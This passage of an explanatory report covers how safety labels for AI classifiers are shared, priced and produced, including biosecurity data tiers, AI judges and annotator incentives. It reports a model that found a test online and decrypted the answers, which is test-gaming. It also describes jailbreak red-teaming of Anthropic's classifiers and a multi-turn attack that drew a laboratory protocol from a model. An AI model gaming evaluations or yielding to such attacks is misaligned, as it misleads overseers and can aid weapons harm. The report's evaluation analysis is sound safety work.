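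Translation doesn't solve the problem for other languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) mentions one hate speech dataset with the categories derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous, and another, AfriHate, with the categories hateful, abusive and neutral. Converting labels from one set of categories to the other requires rereading the messages. Most red-teaming datasets are in English, so a developer with many users in Kenya or Indonesia will find fewer labels worth reusing.

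Annotators who share a language and a set of instructions still disagree. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements, and that clients and managers often decide which values count. A classifier that perfectly copied one of OpenAI's clinicians would match another only about three times in four, so a test on the second clinician's labels would make it look worse than it is. At almost no cost, a shared pool of labels can publish each annotator's answer instead of a single majority verdict, so that anyone reusing the labels can see which cases are disputed.

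Another solution is to let borrowers supply the definition. *DynaGuard* (2025) is a classifier that judges text against rules its user has written. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier Roblox built that adapts to different lists of harms. This approach works for differences that people can put into words, but it helps less when two clinicians read the same rule and still disagree about a reply.

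### How quickly labels date

Labels about misuse can go out of date within months. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

More recent figures come from Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose safety classifier screens conversations for businesses such as banks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company dealt with 15 new threats in two months from April 2026. Updating the classifier by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours of work per threat, and the team could manage only three or four a month. Handling all 15 that way would have taken 600 to 1,350 hours, or $90,000 to $202,500 at the illustrative expert rate of $150 an hour. Sangfor has since automated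 most of the work, but a small developer facing similar costs might want to share them.

The team describes six of the threats in detail. Three were familiar harmful requests in a new style. For these, Sangfor took requests it had already labelled, rewrote them in the new style and kept the labels. The other three were kinds of harm the classifier had never covered, so Sangfor had to start from new examples. One of these was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which a developer outside China might define differently or not want to block.

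A pool should therefore store the plain request separately from whatever disguise it came in, because the plain request will stay useful for longer. Labels about the physical world should stay useful even longer, since a scooter falling into the road will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

### What a shared set can give away

A label can be more dangerous than the text it describes. Many answers online to questions about pathogens are confused, and a person without training can't easily tell which are right. With an expert's labels, they could. The same labels could also help someone build a better classifier or study a disease. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

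AI models can learn from dangerous data as well. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two biological models whose developers deliberately left out data on certain viruses. ESM3, which designs proteins, became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that Evo 2, which models DNA, did little better than chance on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Both models kept their abilities in other areas. These are models of biological sequences, so the results may not carry over to chatbots, but they suggest that keeping a small amount of data private can matter.

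Publishing a test creates a different danger. Once the questions are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any safer. If a model handles every leaked question correctly, then

measured score = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × a

where ℓ is the share of questions that leaked and a is the model's score on questions it has never seen. A model that would refuse 60% of dangerous prompts appears to refuse 80% if half of them have leaked.

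Developers can't undo a leak, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the risk of one grows as a test gets older. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that scores changed substantially when whole test sets entered a model's training data late in training. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three leading models could fill in missing parts of established public tests much more often than parts of newly written ones, which suggests they had seen the public tests before. Encrypting the answers may no longer be enough. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the test online and decrypted its answers.

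It is hard to tell leakage from poor transfer in safety classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that public classifiers did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public tests. The classifiers' training data may have included the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been worded differently. In either case, scores on the public tests were a poor guide to performance on new prompts.

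Anyone who has a filter's training labels can also work out roughly what it has not learned to recognise. Fomin considered this before publishing his results and decided that defenders would gain more than attackers, who can already find weaknesses by trial and error. That argument is reasonable for a general finding about classifiers, but less convincing for the full training set of a filter that guards against pathogens, because a gap in that filter could lead to serious harm and few defenders need the whole set.

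### Sharing less than everything

The simplest precaution is to publish proxies, which are milder questions that leave out the most dangerous details, as the weapons benchmark does. But a proxy measures something slightly different. For example, a high score on a written virology test doesn't show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Proxies are probably even less suitable for training. If classifiers miss dangerous requests just because the wording is unfamiliar, one trained on mild questions could easily miss severe ones.

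A trusted body can instead keep a test private and publish only the scores. *M-GATE*, which tests translation, works this way and releases a few examples from outside the real test. Outsiders then can't reproduce the results or look for wrong labels, so they have to trust whoever holds the test. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because many models run only on their developers' computers, so the developer receives every question and could keep a copy. The body needs either a contract that forbids this or a copy of the model to test on its own machines.

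Another option is to release a classifier instead of its labels, as OpenAI chose to do for images of child abuse. Meta did the same with Llama Guard, which another team adapted into a stricter version and a more permissive one, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes. But a released classifier comes with its makers' definition of harm, and anyone with a copy can study its gaps in private. Fomin published his code but not his trained classifiers. A pool could keep the classifier on its own computers and let approved developers send it messages to check, but the pool would then see conversations from those developers' users.

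### Tiers of access

Approving people one by one allows a pool to share more. The most detailed recent proposal, from Bloomfield and colleagues, covers biological data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses and measurements of how they behave. It divides the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each successive level.

| Level | Data, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
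| 0 | Everything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed accounts, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for a stated use, in a secure environment |
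| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

Pannu, who helped write the proposal, guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0. She thinks the two strictest levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the argument in the journal *Science*, after more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call for safeguards.

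In a secure environment, researchers send in code to run on the data but never receive a copy of the data. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way. Training large AI models in such an environment would require a lot of secure computing power. Under the proposal, Congress would therefore pay for a shared platform, and usage fees could help run it.

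Restricting access to data also causes delays. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and researchers have little chance of appeal. The proposal would guarantee a quick decision and an independent appeal, and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. That exception would need to take effect within days. In January 2020 a Chinese researcher published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus without asking the government's permission, and work on tests and vaccines began at once.

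The levels would not cover data that is already public. They also rest on the assumption that models need measurements of a virus's behaviour to learn its most dangerous traits. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if that became common. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports tiered access but considers it an open question how much data the controls must cover. A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concludes that access controls might stop individuals with few resources but not well-funded groups.

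Others would restrict the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with an NTI plan that would set access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. Current American policy does little to restrict either the data or the tools. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports that the US government's July 2026 rules on dangerous pathogen research mostly leave purely computational work alone, though a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

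Hazard labels for chatbots fall outside the proposal, but similar tiers would suit them. A pool could publish its proxy questions and give vetted developers the dangerous prompts without answers. It could keep expert-graded answers in a secure environment, where a developer could test its classifier and take away only the score. Training a classifier there would be riskier because the classifier might retain some of the answers' content. Staff would therefore have to examine it before release.

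### Which labels to share, and how

Privacy is another reason to restrict access. An attacker would learn very little from conversations about self-harm, but they are extremely private, and removing names may not prevent someone from recognising the writer. For road hazards, the recordings are easier to reuse than the judgements, and the researchers who reused Waymo's scenes still had to label the driving models' paths themselves.

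Officials can't publish the most sensitive nuclear knowledge, but they can share guidance such as the list of risk indicators that Anthropic used.

| Kind of label | Reusability | Danger of sharing | Most suitable form of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations | Moderate: signs of crisis carry over, but good replies vary with language, age and local services | Low for misuse, high for privacy | A members' pool of rewritten or consented conversations, with access by approval |
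| Road hazards | High for recordings, lower for marks given to one car's path | Low, once faces and number plates are blurred | Open release for training, with some test marks held back |
| Pathogen questions | High for requests, lower for graded answers | Very high for detailed answers | Public proxy questions, prompts for vetted developers, and graded answers in a secure environment |
| Nuclear queries | High, because the physics changes slowly | Very high, and often illegal | Labels held by government, with a list of indicators or a classifier for approved developers |

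## Whether AI-made labels remove the need for human ones

Sharing labels saves money because expert judgement is expensive. If a model could recognise a dangerous answer as reliably as a virologist for a few cents, every developer could make its own labels, and it would hardly matter who paid. Developers already rely heavily on AI feedback, meaning labels or preference judgements from a model instead of a person. Whether AI feedback can replace the remaining human work depends on how often models misjudge the hard cases and how much it costs to measure those errors.

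### From human labels to written principles

Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) that a model could do most of the labelling of harmful answers. The company replaced the human comparisons in its earlier preference data with a short list of written principles, called a constitution. A typical principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful or less likely to help with a crime.

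Training began with a model that tried to be helpful whatever the request. It answered prompts written to draw out harmful replies. The team then showed the model each answer and a randomly chosen principle, and asked it to criticise and rewrite the answer. After several rounds of this, the team trained a model on the improved answers.

That model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model used a principle to choose between them, as in a multiple-choice question. If it gave the first answer an 80% chance of being better, the label was 80%. The team used these labels to train a scoring model, and the chatbot learned by trial and error to write answers that scored well.

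Crowd workers judged the new chatbot less harmful than earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. But people wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote about 140,000 more. People also supplied the helpfulness labels.

### Classifiers trained on invented examples

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly describes a safety classifier whose training examples all come from a constitution. For each kind of harm in the constitution, software generates harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. It rewrites them in different formats and with tricks that attackers use, then discards those that fail quality checks. It splits the rest so that related prompts don't appear in both the training and the test data.

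This produced 1,259,451 prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary, and the rest are ordinary. The number of cases for each hazardous one, ρ, is therefore about three, and nobody has to search user traffic for examples. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged innocent questions because they were phrased like harmful ones. The matched pairs address this weakness because a classifier can't separate a well-matched pair by phrasing alone.

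Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) better shows how much human work is left. The team used artificial examples to train classifiers that block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

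Before that, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier version. None found a jailbreak that worked across most of the forbidden questions, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week, four of the 339 participants got past all eight of its test questions. The training examples needed little human time, but testing whether they worked took thousands of hours. At $167 an hour, roughly what Mercor charges for an expert, 3,000 hours would cost about $500,000, although Anthropic offered bounties instead of hourly pay.

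### What one label costs

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the instructions and the case to be judged take up 2,000 tokens, and the model uses 500 to reason and give a verdict:

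cost = (2,000 × $8 + 500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.036

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that ordinary human labels cost $1.30 per comparison of two answers. The last column below shows how much a collection the size of HaloGuard's would cost at each price, with one label per prompt.

| Who makes the label | Assumption | One label | 1.26 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Five minutes at $167 an hour | $13.90 | $17.5 million |
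| Ordinary annotator | Published estimate | $1.30 | $1.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,500 tokens in all | $0.036 | $45,000 |

One expert label costs as much as nearly 390 model labels. The saving is especially large when hazards are rare. Clinicians would have to read 1.2 million randomly chosen ChatGPT messages to find 120 with signs of psychosis or mania, which would cost about $3.3 million. Fable 5.2 could read them for about $43,000. If it caught 95% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages, clinicians would have to check only the roughly 12,100 messages it flagged. At a minute each, that would take 200 hours and cost $34,000, bringing the total to about 2% of the cost of having clinicians read everything.

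On a small budget, model labels may also train a better system than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* compared the two kinds of preference data at equal cost. Models trained on synthetic data did better at low budgets. As spending rose, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarising text. The results held at human label prices from $1.00 to $1.60. The study didn't cover hazards, where expert labels cost about ten times as much, which would make it harder for human data to catch up.

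A fairer comparison would allow for errors. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it is correct:

cost per correct answer = cost per attempt / chance of being correct

Researchers found that the lowest cost of getting a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem halved every few months from May 2024 to February 2025. By the same measure, if a model's hazard labels cost 3.6 cents each and 90% of them are right, each correct label costs 4 cents.

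Hazard labels don't fit the formula well. It assumes someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded, as with a mathematical problem that has a known answer. If a model labels 1,000 answers about viruses and gets 100 wrong, the buyer doesn't know which 100, and finding them may require the virologist the model was supposed to replace. The formula also assumes experts are almost always right, but OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed.

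### How well model judges agree with experts

Some model judges do about as well as people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, had six annotators label 30 replies each. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time and was about as consistent with them as they were with one another. A judge from another company did equally well.

A similar percentage can mean much less. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts decided whether replies from AI counsellors were harmful, and a model judge agreed with them in 78% to 87% of cases. But the verdicts were so lopsided that chance alone would have produced agreement of somewhere between 64% and 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

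κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge scored 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA*. But it caught at least 91.5% of the replies that the experts considered harmful, so it could still be useful for deciding which replies experts should read.

Agreement rates can also hide a consistent bias. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with two medically trained annotators on 88 conversations. On whether the safety guidance was good, the model agreed with one annotator 66% of the time and with the other 76%, while the annotators agreed with each other only 57% of the time. But the model rated 61 of the conversations "strong" overall, while the annotators rated 42 that way after settling their disagreements.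 A developer relying on the model would have thought its chatbot considerably safer than the annotators did.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), one expert on shipping dangerous cargo accepted only 74% of a Gemini judge's scores, and another accepted 71%.

The most relevant evidence concerns chemical and biological weapons. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models in conversations where an automated attacker pressed harder each round. One model refused a hazardous request in the first round but supplied a complete laboratory protocol by the fifth. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each model resisted the attacker, from 0 to 100. It also scored how useful the models' answers to a separate set of dangerous questions would be to an attacker. Three experts then scored 50 conversations and 50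 answers without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores.

The experts agreed closely with one another. The judge put the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would be an identical order), but scored the models' defences 23.8 points too high on average. Its scores tended to be most inflated where the experts thought the model had behaved worst. On the dangerous answers, the correlation was 0.63, and the judge overstated their usefulness by 18.4 points. For a single conversation, the judge's score could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points below the experts' average to 75 above.

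Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. That would be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of its chatbot, but not for a regulator deciding whether either is safe to release. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well do better.

A few expert labels can correct some of the bias. Jin and colleagues used the experts' scores to adjust the judge's ratings of the dangerous answers, which lowered the models' averages from 69–78 to 52–56. If each of the experts' 300 scores took five minutes at $167 an hour, they would have cost about $4,200. But a correction based on 50 answers is rough, and it may not work for the next generation of models.

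### Judges, new models and their own work

The Center for AI Safety encountered this problem when it tested AI systems on paid freelance work such as architectural drawings. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the Center tuned an automated judge on four older systems until it accepted about as many projects as human evaluators did. The judge then overestimated the success of two newer models, by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

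A newer model may write a dangerous answer that looks harmless unless the reader works through the chemistry, and an AI judge tuned on older models' cruder answers could miss it. To check whether the judge misses such answers, a developer would have to buy some new human labels for each major release.

Models may also be biased towards their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that models' bias towards their own judgements, and those of related models, persists after researchers allow for differences in quality. One possible reason is that models rate whatever is familiar more highly. Another is that a model writes in the style it rates highly, and so scores its own work well.

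In the weapons test, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from other GPT models 7.9 points higher than five judges from other model families did on average, a larger gap than for any other family's answers. This bias made the other GPT models look worse, because a higher score meant an answer was more useful to an attacker. A developer can reduce the problem by using judges from several companies, but judges trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

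Even so, AI does remove some human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own everyday work, dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. On the remaining tasks, the best models met 65% of the standard, and people would have had to find and fix the mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Labelling obvious threats and insults is probably similar to the chart-making task, while grading answers about virology is closer to the remaining tasks.

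### Certifying the easy cases

Human checking can't be limited to cases the model finds difficult, because the worst mistakes may be among those it confidently calls harmless. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of the messages its model clears is really hazardous. A standard rule of thumb says that if people check n random cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below

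3 / n

The developer therefore needs people to read about 30,000 cleared messages and find no hazards. At a minute each and $167 an hour, that costs $83,500. If they find even one hazard, they must read more. The cost doesn't fall as the model improves, because it depends on how much assurance the developer wants.

People also write the principles and decide what counts as harm, as NNSA's experts did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier before checking its artificial prompts. If a constitution leaves out a hazard, the examples generated from it will too, however many there are.

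### Why accurate suggestions discourage checking

Labelling platforms often show annotators a model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, point out in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that annotators have less to gain from checking these suggestions as they become more accurate.

Suppose each suggestion is right with probability p. Checking costs the annotator c in time and effort and always reveals the right answer, and the employer pays a bonus B for every correct label. An annotator who accepts everything earns pB on average, while one who checks earns B − c. Checking is worthwhile only if

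B − c ≥ pB, or B ≥ c / (1 − p)

If c is $1, the bonus must be at least $10 when the model is right 90% of the time, $100 at 99% and $1,000 at 99.9%. The employer has to pay the bonus on every label, including the 99 in 100 that a 99% accurate model had already got right.

Auditing a random tenth of the labels doesn't help, because the bonus for each audited label would have to be ten times as large. Like the bonus, ordinary test questions with known answers fail because the model probably gets them right, so an annotator can pass by copying its answers.

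Real checking can be more or less careful. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, let the annotator choose an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs c(e) and catches a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). If the employer pays B per correct label, the annotator increases their effort until

B × (1 − p) × q′(e) = c′(e)

q′(e) is the improvement in the catch rate from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the extra cost. Solving for B again puts 1 − p in the denominator, so the simple formula has the right shape, but the exact amount depends on how quickly effort raises the catch rate. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − p), and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

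More elaborate payment rules, such as a prize for a perfect batch, might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that the minimum cost under these rules grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − p), where p is accuracy, at least for annotators who don't mind risk. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would double that minimum instead of multiplying it by ten. But the minimum still rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, and the proof doesn't show that a real scheme could cost that little.

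Both results apply when employers cannot fine annotators. In the simple example, an employer who could fine annotators $100 for each missed error could pay them little more than the $1 it costs to check. But an annotator earning $15 an hour could hardly risk a $100 fine.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may respond by doing without human checks or by choosing a less reliable model that keeps people alert. The article recommends models that are predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and all its errors fall among the 5% of cases it marks as uncertain. One in five of those cases is then wrong, so a $5 bonus is enough, and the employer needs to offer it only on those cases, for a total of $25 per 100 cases instead of $10,000. However, a model may be confidently wrong about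 a kind of rare hazard it has never seen.

### Planting mistakes for annotators to find

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that works even when errors are unpredictable. The employer deliberately inserts wrong model suggestions into a small share of tasks, ρ_s, called "sentinels". The employer knows the right answers to these tasks and pays a bonus only when the annotator corrects a sentinel. Annotators know the share but not which tasks are sentinels.

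In the simple version, where checking always finds the error, the annotator will check if

ρ_s × bonus ≥ c

If 5% of tasks contain sentinels and checking a task costs $1, the bonus has to be $20. The employer pays it on one task in 20, so the average cost is $1 per task, however accurate the model is. With a model that is 99% accurate, the accuracy bonus would cost $100 per task.

The employer can easily make sentinels in bulk by altering the model's suggestions, but annotators may notice if the errors look artificial. It can also reuse mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural, but a developer may have very few of these for a rare hazard. The employer would need 500 sentinels for 10,000 tasks. Having three experts verify each one, at $13.90 per check, would add about $21,000 to the $10,000 in bonuses. The total is still far below the $1 million that accuracy bonuses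 would cost, and the employer could reuse some of the sentinels.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea on two existing datasets, a survey of American voters and a set of protein data. They combined sentinels with a rule that sends people the cases where the model's predictions are likely to be furthest off. For estimates of the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

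These savings come from calculations, because nobody hired annotators for the experiment. Yin and colleagues assumed a particular relationship between effort and accuracy, and that annotators are all alike and respond rationally to the bonus. Real annotators miss rare hazards partly out of habit, as the contest with images of blood cells showed. Sentinels might also help with that, since they would raise the share of wrong suggestions from 1% to about 6% and give people more practice at finding them. When the material is distressing, however, planted hazards would expose annotators to more of it, and the employer should pay for that exposure.

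### Fewer labels at a higher price

The following invented budget shows how a project to label 100,000 cases might change. In the old version, two ordinary annotators judge every case. In the new version, a model judges every case and three experts judge the 2,000 hardest.

| Item | Mostly human | Mostly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators, 200,000 labels at $1.30 | $260,000 | $0 |
| Model, 100,000 labels at $0.036 | $0 | $3,600 |
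| Experts, 6,000 labels at $13.90 | $0 | $83,500 |
| Writing principles and red teaming, 400 hours at $167 | $0 | $66,800 |
| **Total** | **$260,000** | **$153,900** |

Human labels fall by 97%, but the total cost falls by only about 41%, because each remaining label costs over ten times as much. If the buyer also has people read 30,000 cleared cases to certify the result, the total rises to $237,400 and most of the saving disappears. Training the labellers would add to the cost of each label. Sun and colleagues plan practice rounds and consistency checks for the people who will judge their difficult road scenes.

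AI-made labels save much more money on hazards that ordinary people can recognise and models already handle well, since those need few experts. Labelling by crowd workers was never really an option for pathogens and weapons, because they can't judge the answers. AI feedback lets a developer cover many more such cases for the same money, but experts still have to write the rules and check the results. Developers' growing spending on expert annotators suggests that human work is already shifting towards these tasks, although the published figures don't separate hazards from other subjects.
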